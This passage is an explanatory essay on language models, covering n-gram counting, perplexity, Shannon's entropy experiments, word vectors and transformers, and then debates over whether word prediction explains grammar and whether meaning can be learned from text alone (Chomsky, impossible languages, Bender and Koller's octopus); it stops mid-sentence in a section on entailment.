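# The limits of language models as word-sequence predictors, and the risks that come with scale

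## What a language model is, from word counts to transformers

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "She poured some milk into her", a good model assigns a high probability to "coffee" as the next word and a very low one to "refrigerator". Speech recognisers have used language models since the 1970s. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are also language models, but with a good deal of further training. Researchers disagree about whether a system built to predict words has limits that come from the task of prediction, and whether its risks are new or larger versions of old ones.

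*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained on string prediction, which means estimating how likely a token is, given the text before it or around it. A token is the unit the model reads and predicts, which can be a word, part of a word or a character. The definition covers n-gram models, which count short word sequences; word vectors, which turn each word into a list of numbers; and pretrained transformers, the neural networks inside today's chatbots. The paper describes all of these as "systems trained to predict sequences of words". It says they differ in the size of their training datasets and in the "spheres of influence" they can affect, and that growth in both brings "new kinds of risk".

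### Probability, surprise and perplexity

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into a product of next-word probabilities:

$$P(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

A system that can estimate the probability of each possible next word after any beginning can also score a whole text. It can also write text by drawing a word from those probabilities, adding it to the context and repeating.

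To test a model, researchers take text that it has not seen and average its surprise at the words that actually come. The surprise at a word of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits: nothing for a certainty, one bit for a coin flip, about ten bits for a one-in-a-thousand word. The average is the cross-entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

and perplexity is 2 to the power *H*. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it faced 100 equally likely words at each step. Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a modern model, consists of adjusting the model's parameters until the cross-entropy on a huge collection of text is as low as they will take it. Cross-entropy is therefore both the yardstick and the prediction objective.

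Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, explain that a model's cross-entropy cannot be lower than the entropy of the language itself, which is the surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor. The gap between the two measures how inaccurate the model is. The theory assumes that the statistics of the language stay the same throughout a text, which is not true of English, so every figure for the entropy of English is an approximation.

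### Counting words

Nobody can count how often each possible beginning of a sentence occurs, because most sentences are new. An n-gram model avoids this problem by using only the last *n* − 1 words of context, which is one word for a bigram model and two for a trigram model. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov did the same with letters in 1913, when he sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and calculated the chance of a vowel given the previous one or two letters.

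A bigram model is small enough to build by hand. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". They add a marker to the start and end of each sentence, count the adjacent pairs, and divide each count by the number of times the first member of the pair occurs.

| Previous token | Next token | Count of the pair | Count of the previous token | Probability |
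|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | I | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| start | Sam | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| I | am | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| I | do | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| am | Sam | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| am | end | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Sam | I | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Sam | end | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Each of the other seven words has a single continuation, with probability 1. "I am" is not a sentence in the corpus, but its probability under the model is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9. Averaged over the three predictions, the cross-entropy is about 0.72 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 1.65, much lower than is typical for real text.

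The model has counted every word in "I like green eggs and ham", and every pair except "I like". That zero count makes the pair's probability zero, so the probability of the whole sentence is zero and its perplexity is infinite. The usual repair, smoothing, moves some probability from pairs that occurred to pairs that did not. The crudest version adds one to every count. With eleven possible next tokens (ten words and the end marker), the probability of "like" after "I" rises from 0 to 1/14, but that of "am" after "I" drops sharply, from 2/3 to 3/14. Better methods mix the bigram estimate with the plain frequency of the word. None of these methods fixes a deeper problem, which is that the table treats "like" and "love" as unrelated entries, so the counts for one don't help predict the other.

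Longer contexts improve prediction. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity fell from 962 with single-word frequencies to 170 with bigrams and 109 with trigrams. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ different four-word sequences. A four-gram model trained on his works ends up copying him, and one of its random sentences contains a run of words taken directly from *King John*.

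An n-gram model stores a table of counts, and for decades engineers used it to choose among the outputs of other programs. If a speech recogniser produces both "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" as possible transcriptions, the language model picks the likelier string. Translation systems used language models in the same way. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models at Google that were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams.

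### How predictable English is

Counting gives a loose upper limit on the entropy of English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon got a tighter estimate by having a person predict the text. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was told the right letter after each guess. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, and most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was correct. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

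The guess numbers are enough to restore the text. An identical twin of the guesser, given the list "1, 1, 1, 5, 1 …", would make the same guesses in the same order and stop at the same letters. The list therefore carries the same information as the passage, and since it consists mostly of ones, it is easy to compress. From this Shannon derived limits for the entropy per letter *F*. If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that took *i* guesses, then

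$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i .$$

If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, English text would have an entropy of 4.76 bits per character. Accounting for letter frequencies alone lowers that to about 4. Shannon estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when about 100 characters of context were given, in which case 80 of 100 first guesses at the next character were right.

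Shannon's experiment had only one subject, his wife, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. They repeated the game online with 683 people and collected 172,954 predictions. The lowest upper limit they measured was about 1.41 bits per letter, at 70 characters, and a curve fitted to their results gave about 1.22 bits for unlimited context. The lower figure depends on the choice of curve, and some participants may have looked the sentences up. Still, a little above one bit per letter seems a fair estimate of how well people predict English.

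### Word vectors

The bigram model failed on "I like" because it had no way to represent similarity between words. Word vectors add this, based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, "tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup", "drink" and "hot".

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, worked at Google on the skip-gram model, the best-known method in the software package word2vec. It takes each word of a text in turn and predicts the words within *c* places on either side. Training maximises

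$$\sum_{(w,\,o)} \log P(o \mid w), \qquad P(o \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{u}\exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)} .$$

The sum on the left covers every pair of a centre word *w* and a neighbour *o* in the text; *v* is a word's vector as the centre, and *v*′ is its vector as a neighbour. The dot product of two vectors is large when they point the same way, and the fraction turns dot products into probabilities. Since "tea" and "coffee" have many of the same neighbours, training pushes their vectors together. The order of words within the window makes no difference.

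The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, often hundreds of thousands of words, so Mikolov and colleagues replaced it with negative sampling, which needs less computation because the model only has to distinguish a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) points out that this is a different objective, which no longer models the probability of a context word given a centre word. Even the original objective gives no probability for a sentence. Word vectors of this kind are therefore language models only in a loose sense, and the family that Bender and colleagues describe is less uniform than their sentence suggests.

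The vectors capture relations between words as well as similarity, even though the models were trained only on a prediction task. Take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain", add "France", and the nearest word is "Paris". In 2014, Goldberg and Levy wrote that "we don't really know" why the method gives good representations. Karkada and colleagues gave a better answer in 2025, showing that such models learn the main patterns in a table of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on this result. The analogies come from the same table. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) that the analogies survive even if one deletes from the corpus every pair that shows the relation, such as "king" with "queen". The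 relation must then be recoverable from how the two words occur with all the other words.

This generation of models stores one vector per word, typically a few hundred numbers, learned from a window of a few words. Developers used the vectors as input features for other programs, which labelled names in a text or sorted reviews into positive and negative. With these vectors, the programs needed fewer labelled examples, which people have to make by hand. Bender and colleagues cite a similar gain from ELMo, a later system whose vectors vary with the sentence. A model with ELMo needed 1 per cent of the training data to match the score its rival reached with 10 per cent.

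### Transformers

A single vector for "bank" has to represent both the side of a river and a place that lends money. Recurrent networks could use the sentence as context, because they read it word by word and carry a running summary forward. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that they are slow to train and to use because each step has to wait for the one before. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their transformer, built for translation, relates words to one another through attention alone.

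Attention starts with a vector for every token. In each layer, roughly speaking, the network compares the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions, turns the closeness of each match into a weight, and mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "She put the letter in the drawer and locked it", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "drawer". After many layers, the vector at a position reflects the whole context, so "bank" near "river" has a different vector from "bank" near "loan". The network can process all positions at once, so training makes good use of parallel hardware.

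The units are tokens, usually chosen by a procedure called byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give the example of the string "abcababc", where "ab" becomes a unit and then "abc" does. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, so no word is wholly unknown.

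Transformers that write text predict the next token, and each position can use only the positions before it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model trained by masked prediction instead, which hides some of the tokens and trains the network to restore them from the text on both sides. BERT's training hides 15 per cent of the tokens, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). With one added output layer and a little further training, BERT set new records on eleven language tasks. It is poorly suited to generating text, though, because the text to the right has not been written yet. Next-token models became the usual choice for general text generation. One such system can summarise, answer questions, translate and write code, sometimes after a handful of examples and sometimes after none.

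A transformer stores its parameters, the numbers that set how positions in a text are matched and mixed. BERT had 340 million of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, and Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion in 2021. Transformers can also use far more context than n-gram models. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated Shannon's game with four open models. They note that large language models are essentially trained to succeed at this game. With 100 characters of context, the models' surprisal per character was within Shannon's limits. On web text it kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poetry it seemed to level off, but Scheibner and colleagues cannot say whether that reflects poetry itself or the mix of texts used to train the models.

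Training data grew less steadily than Bender and colleagues suggested in 2021. They list 16 gigabytes of text for BERT, 570 for GPT-3 and 745 for Switch-C, but the Google n-gram model of 2007 was trained on roughly 10,000 gigabytes, assuming about five characters per token. The comparison is rough, since later developers filtered their text heavily. Models have also since gone well past the 2007 figure. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Still, dataset size cannot explain the difference between an n-gram model and a transformer of 2020, which learned much more from each sentence.

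A transformer fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both. Developers therefore add post-training. They first train the model on demonstrations, such as written conversations in which an assistant answers well. The objective is still to predict the next token, but on a small, chosen body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This stage optimizes for the score instead of the likelihood of existing text. Bender and colleagues wrote before chatbots had made post-training routine. Today's chatbots still fit their definition of a language model because they are first trained to predict strings, but they have also been trained to produce answers that score well.

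### Two claims

The first claim in the 2021 passage is that the prediction objective limits what language models can explain about language and what they can do. Bender and colleagues hold that these models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form, the observable side of language (letters, sounds, word order) rather than its meaning. This claim is hard to judge as it stands, because a limit that people blame on "the objective" could have any of four sources.

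The limit could lie in the data. If nothing in a body of text connects the word "coconut" with coconuts, no method of learning from that text will supply the connection. Bender and Alexander Koller make this point with a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on human messages.

Errors could also come from the training objective itself. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy would match the probabilities in its source text, so where a mistake appears more often than its correction, the model would give the mistake a higher probability.

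Real models fall short of that optimum because they learn with finite data and resources. The zero for "I like green eggs and ham" was one such failure, and a different learner could avoid it with the same three sentences and the same objective. In the one model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, prediction from short contexts stabilized early in training, while the use of distant text improved gradually.

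Finally, a language model needs a procedure for turning the probabilities it learns in training into text. Normally, the procedure generates one token at a time and does not revise earlier ones, but there are alternatives. Baptista and colleagues describe diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once, though these do not yet outperform the recent models that write token by token.

More text and bigger networks help a model that has learned too little, but they don't fix a fault in the optimum and may even bring the model closer to that optimum.

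The other claim is that growth in scale and reach creates new kinds of risk. Scale refers to a model's parameters, training data and computation. Reach refers to the people, decisions and computer systems that a deployed model affects. One can grow without the other. The n-gram model of 2007 was very large but ranked candidate translations inside another program, whereas a chatbot's words go directly to readers and, in some products, become commands that other software runs. Researchers use scaling laws to describe how prediction improves regularly with scale, but these laws don't establish whether the risks only get bigger or, as Bender and colleagues maintain, change in kind.

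## Whether predicting words explains how language works

Linguists rejected word prediction as a theory of language long before anyone built a large model. In 1957 Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative linguistics, which describes a language by the rules that generate its sentences, compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

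Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Probably nobody had ever said either of them, or any part of them, so he inferred that every statistical model would have to reject both "on identical grounds". Yet English speakers can tell that the first is grammatical but meaningless and that the second is not a sentence. Sprouse and colleagues add that people read the second in the flat tone of a list and find it hard to remember even after several repetitions.

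The argument depends on a premise that Chomsky left unstated, as Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out: that a model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. This is true of raw counts, but a smoothing method by Turing and Good had been in print since 1953. Pereira also tried the two sentences on an actual model, a bigram model with 16 hidden word classes:

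$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{16} P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid c)$$

The previous word *x* makes some classes more likely than others, and each class *c* has its own probabilities for the next word *y*. The fitting procedure uses no class labels and searches for the 16 classes that best predict the training text, in this case from newspapers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar class probabilities, so the model can use pairs like "new plans" to estimate the probability of the unseen pair "green ideas". For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the model needs about 640,000 numbers, compared with 400 million for a full table of pairs. It made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the second. Sprouse and colleagues report that even ordinary trigrams make the reversed string about 38 times less probable.

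The argument therefore fails for Chomsky's own example, but a narrower version still holds because probability and grammaticality are different things. His two strings can be compared fairly because they have the same words and the same length, but a long grammatical sentence about an obscure subject will usually be less probable than a short ungrammatical one about the weather. Pereira's model also looks back only one word, so it can't use "keys" to predict that "The keys to the old cabinet" should continue with "are".

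### The noisy channel

Engineers did not need a theory of grammar, but they did need some reason to think that the probability of a string would help with a task. For speech recognition they had a good one. The speaker has a string of words *T* in mind, noise and sloppy pronunciation corrupt it on the way, and the recogniser receives a sound *S* and tries to recover the original. It picks

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \; P(S \mid T)\,P(T).$$

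The noisy-channel model of speech recognition scores each candidate transcription on two factors. The first is how well it fits the sound. The second is the probability the language model gives it, which decides between candidates like "back soonish" and "bassoon dish" when the sound fits both. This is a fair description of speech recognition because the speaker did say a particular string of words.

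By 2004 researchers were applying the same formula to translation, document search, summarising and question answering. The British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones asked whether it made sense for these tasks. As Bender and colleagues present her answer, researchers who use a language model for a task have three choices. They can accept the noisy-channel picture of the task, give up on theoretical insight and treat the model as "just some convenient technology", or assume a statistical relation between inputs, outputs and meanings that is known to be false.

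The noisy-channel picture is odd almost everywhere outside speech. Spärck Jones (2004) remarked in *Language modelling's generative model* that translating Shakespeare into Turkish this way means supposing that he wrote in Turkish and that the English is a garbled copy. The picture is even odder for question answering, because if the system recovers something the questioner already had in mind, "why did he ask the question?"

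The false assumption comes from an appendix in which she starts from a more sensible picture. Source and translation both express a meaning *M*, and the system sums over all the meanings the source might have. To get from there back to the noisy-channel formula, one has to assume that

$$P(S \mid T, M) = P(S \mid T),$$

which means that once the translation is known, the meaning carries no further information about the source. Suppose that the English translation contains the word "bank". The French original may have had *rive* or *banque*, and the meaning settles which, so the assumption is wrong. This also means that the choice is less than three-way. The false assumption and the noisy channel are two routes to one formula, and the real alternative to both is to do without a justification.

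Most of this probably does not apply to a chatbot, for a simple algebraic reason.

A chatbot directly estimates *P*(*T* | *S*), the probability of an answer given the question. Because it doesn't reverse the formula, it doesn't need an imagined original. It also doesn't need an assumption about meaning, because *P*(*T* | *S*) already sums over all possible meanings, whatever they are.

Spärck Jones's complaint about "convenient technology" still has force. The formula doesn't define a summary, so people must already know what one is to collect texts paired with their summaries. The same is true of developers who write demonstrations for post-training today. She also expected performance to level off because language modelling relies on averages and would not fit individual cases well. That reason is weaker for a transformer, whose predictions depend on the whole text it is given. Trained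 transformers can also be studied, and Bender and colleagues accept that what such models learn about linguistic structure raises interesting linguistic questions.

### Prediction and explanation

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi makes the strongest claim about what language models learn. His paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024) argues that these models are genuine theories of language, with representations of syntax and meaning inside them, and that their success undermines nearly every strong claim that part of language is innate. Chomsky and others had held that children hear too little to learn grammar with general learning abilities, so they must have a faculty specific to language. Pereira had already objected that, although a learner needs constraints to generalise from limited data, nothing in learning theory requires those constraints to be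 specific to language.

Chomsky finds the notion of success in statistical work strange. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, quotes him as saying that this work "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

A standard example shows what he thinks is missing. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" They move the "is" of the main clause, even though another "is" comes before it. A good language model will give the correct question a high probability, but a theory of grammar has to state the rule, which refers to clauses and not to word positions. It should also explain why no known language has a rule like "move the first *is*".

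A language model's success at predicting words does not show which rules the language follows. Language models write good program code, and the designers of programming languages define their syntax with explicit phrase-structure rules. That success is not evidence that Python has no grammar, and fluent English from a neural network is likewise not evidence that English has none. It can show that a learner without a built-in grammar is able to pick up the patterns, which counts against the claim that this is impossible. The strength of that evidence depends on how much text the model was trained on. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, stress that models need many orders of magnitude more language than a child gets.

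The answer also depends on what a linguistic theory is meant to describe. In *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2024) proposes that language models are scientific models of a public language, which is external and social, and not of its speakers' mental processes. On that view, how children learn language is irrelevant. But the dispute with Chomsky is about minds, and researchers can test his side's reply.

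### Impossible languages

Generative linguists hold that people can naturally acquire only some of the languages one could invent. On this view, humans couldn't naturally acquire a language whose rules depend on counting words, for example. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model learns possible and impossible languages equally well, it can't explain why all human languages are of the possible kind.

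Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They took English text meant to resemble what a child encounters, made several versions by altering every sentence with a different rule for each version, and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each. The table applies the main rules to "The old dog sleeps by the kitchen door", treating each word as one token. The diamond stands for a special marker.

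| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Any order |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | An arbitrary order, repeated for every eight-word sentence |
| Even-odd | Every other word first, then the rest | The dog by kitchen old sleeps the door |
| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after the marker | The old dog ◆ door kitchen the by sleeps |
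| Late verb marker | Put the verb's ending four words after it | The old dog sleep by the kitchen door ◆ |

Each altered language had a control close to normal English, with the same markers in natural places. Kallini and colleagues trained five models per language and measured perplexity throughout training. The controls always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by fixed shuffles, while reversed sentences were much closer to the control and late markers barely changed overall perplexity. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted the markers alone. The models did best when the marker directly followed the verb, worse when it came four tokens later, and worse still when it came four words later.

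The random shuffle is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffling a sentence of ten different words can add as much as log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits of randomness, or about 2.2 bits per word, which even a perfect predictor could not avoid. A fixed shuffle can be undone, so the text is in principle exactly as predictable as English, and GPT-2's trouble with it is due to GPT-2 itself. This is good evidence against the claim that models learn everything with equal ease. But the gaps were small for the languages with counting rules, which matter most to linguists. The control is also less natural than it looks, since "put the marker right after the verb" makes no reference to phrases either. Tim Hunter, in a 2025 reply that Ziv and colleagues cite, objected that the study never compares impossible languages with ones whose rules are based on phrases.

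*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and most of the effect disappeared. The study applied six alterations to each language, and the real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal did so in only two. Russian and Italian were harder to learn than every altered version of the other languages. The count of 28 is a crude measure, because it gives tiny and large differences the same weight, and one of the alterations only swaps the first and third tokens. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokeniser and training schedule from the earlier study, and they acknowledge that these choices could have changed the result. Still, a preference that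 depends on such details is unlikely to explain why human languages are as they are.

Both studies used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on the same kinds of altered English. The figures below are the percentages by which perplexity exceeded the control's.

| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
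|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Even-odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Late verb marker | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely on meaning more than on grammar, and so master impossible languages almost as well as possible ones. The results support this for reversals and late markers, but a gap of 17 per cent remains for fixed shuffles, and it did not shrink within the Qwen family between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. A bigger problem is that the larger models had been pretrained on trillions of tokens before they saw any altered text, so they were learning to rearrange a language they already knew rather than acquiring a first language.

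Bowers and Mitchell argue that the results as a whole refute language models as models of human language, because the models learn many impossible languages easily and the ones they find hard are close to random. Two of the Kallini study's co-authors reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that the pattern of successes and failures is more useful than a verdict, because it can show which learning biases help with language.

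Their main candidate is information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated it with artificial languages of six symbols. They generated several independent sequences and interleaved them, so that the nearest *k* symbols gave no information at all about the next one:

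$$I(W; C_n) = 0 \quad \text{for all } n \le k,$$

where *W* is the next symbol, *C*ₙ is the *n* symbols before it, and *I* is the information that one gives about the other. The control languages contained the same sequences laid end to end. GPT-2 got within 1 per cent of the best possible cross-entropy on all of them, up to *k* = 8, but it took longer as *k* grew. So the bias affected speed and not the final result, at least for languages this simple. A model trained by masked prediction showed no such delay, which suggests that the bias may come from predicting left to right, though the two models differ in other ways too.

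Architecture also seems to matter. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small study restricted to English, GPT-2 learned normal text more efficiently than some impossible variants, while LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, showed almost no difference. If that holds up, knowing that a system predicts words isn't enough to tell which languages it will learn easily.

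The evidence about humans is less clear-cut than the debate tends to assume. In an experiment by Musso and colleagues in 2003, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real language, but their brain activity differed. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the brain's language networks as progressively inhibited as people process impossible structures. Kallini and colleagues looked for a comparable difference inside GPT-2. They swapped internal vectors between sentences with singular and plural subjects to trace how the model carries the subject's number to the verb marker. They found the same route for the natural rule and the counting rules, though the model developed it sooner for the natural one. Brain scans and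 vector swaps are very different measurements, but if people can learn impossible rules at a normal pace and still process them differently, we can't tell from learning curves alone whether a model is like them.

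## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A system could learn every grammatical pattern of English and still have nothing to connect the sentences with what they are about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that this is true of any system trained purely to predict text (NLU is short for natural language understanding). Their complaint is not that the models of 2020 were too small or had read too little. They hold that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it gets. The argument goes like this:

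1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. So a system trained on those data has nothing from which it could learn the relation.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. When somebody says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window in a room that speaker and listener share. Words also have a conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses, and listeners combine it with what they know about the situation. That is how they work out that a photographer who wants someone to "do a Napoleon" is asking for a pose with one hand inside the coat. Conventional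 meanings also lead outside language on this account, since it must be possible to check a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

The argument is fairly narrow and applies to base models trained on text. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from sentence pairs with labels such as "entailed", because the labels carry information beyond form. By the same reasoning, a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers is at least partly exempt.

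### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. A and B, two English speakers on separate desert islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. He has never seen anything they write about. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

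O handles small talk well, because its purpose is mostly social and his replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends detailed building instructions. O can't build one because he doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but he knows how B used to answer similarly worded messages, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself, as readers generally do. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no useful answer, and A would have discovered the deception if she had survived.

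It is hard to dispute that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller's further prediction, that his replies would eventually give him away, is less secure. They argue that people keep having new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that generalises does not need to memorise every pair. Even Pereira's small bigram model could score word pairs it had never seen.

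The bear message seems a poor test of whether a system has learned meaning. When Bender and Koller gave it to GPT-2, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots will give sensible advice. They are not a clean counterexample, because they have been through post-training and their training text includes a great deal about bears, whereas O had only the messages of two people. But Bender and Koller can't attribute the difference to the amount of text, since they say that the amount is irrelevant and that O can listen for as long as he wants.

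They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds through short sessions with a speaker but not through television or radio. Television has pictures, though, so the children who watched it could see the world but lacked interaction. The studies are good evidence about children, but weak evidence about how much information a body of text contains.

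### The phrase "stochastic parrot"

In 2021 Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They also said that no intent to communicate lies behind a language model's text, and that the text doesn't rest on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking.

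Researchers can test by experiment whether a network contains a model of the world, as they did with Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game. The claim that a language model's text has no intent behind it is harder to test. The artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) defends this claim in a line-by-line reading of the passage. He grants that the training data are full of people sharing thoughts with a listener, but says the text preserves only the surface of this, not the intent. He finds it harder to defend the claim that the text is produced without a model of the reader, because developers use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader.

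In May 2026 Bender clarified in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis about them. She also allowed that models trained on images and text together may meet the 2020 definition of understanding in a very thin way. If the phrase is a description, a high benchmark score can't refute it, and nobody can use it to predict which tasks models will fail at. This reading fits the phrase better than the surrounding passage, where "no model of the world" looks like a claim that could turn out false. Bender, Costello and colleagues treat the phrase as a metaphor in an interview article about its effect on popular and educational debate.

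### What assertions in program code give away

The premise that training data contain only form is literally true of text. The inference that meaning therefore cannot be learned from text alone is weaker, because people choose their words partly for what they mean, and those choices could leave traces in the text.

Bender and Koller discuss a case of this. Suppose somebody trains a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shows it what the programs do when they run. The model should then be unable to run a program, since a program's meaning is how it turns inputs into outputs. Colleagues objected that such code includes unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the right result. A test might set *x* to 3 and then assert that *x* equals 3. Programmers expect their assertions to hold, so these lines contain information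 about values. Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that a learner would need a built-in ability to recognise and interpret the tests, which would amount to partial grounding. This is a large concession, because unit tests are text like the rest of the code.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could learn from assertions. Their learner can check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value in all contexts, as in simple arithmetic, these checks are enough for the learner to match expressions that have equal values. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that equals its target. It stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3", so it can tell that the two are equal.

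The method can fail when values depend on context. For example, each program in one family checks whether a number *n* is less than a hidden number *M*, and the learner has to work out when the result equals "True". If the learner has asked about every *n* up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes, *M* could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the answer changes at the next number. For any finite list of questions, some finite *M* would give the same answers as an infinite one, so no procedure can learn the whole family.

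This theorem gives Bender and Koller only weak support. A learner that could run the programs, but only for finitely many values of *n*, would have the same difficulty, which therefore comes from finite evidence and has little to do with text. The theorem also requires the learner to be right in every context. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner can find everything it needs with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

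### Traces of entailment in ordinary text

One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that this relation can be worked out from the probabilities of texts, given certain assumptions about the people who write them.

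The simplest version assumes that speakers pick at random from all the sentences they believe to be true. Write *p*(*xy*) for the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. Then

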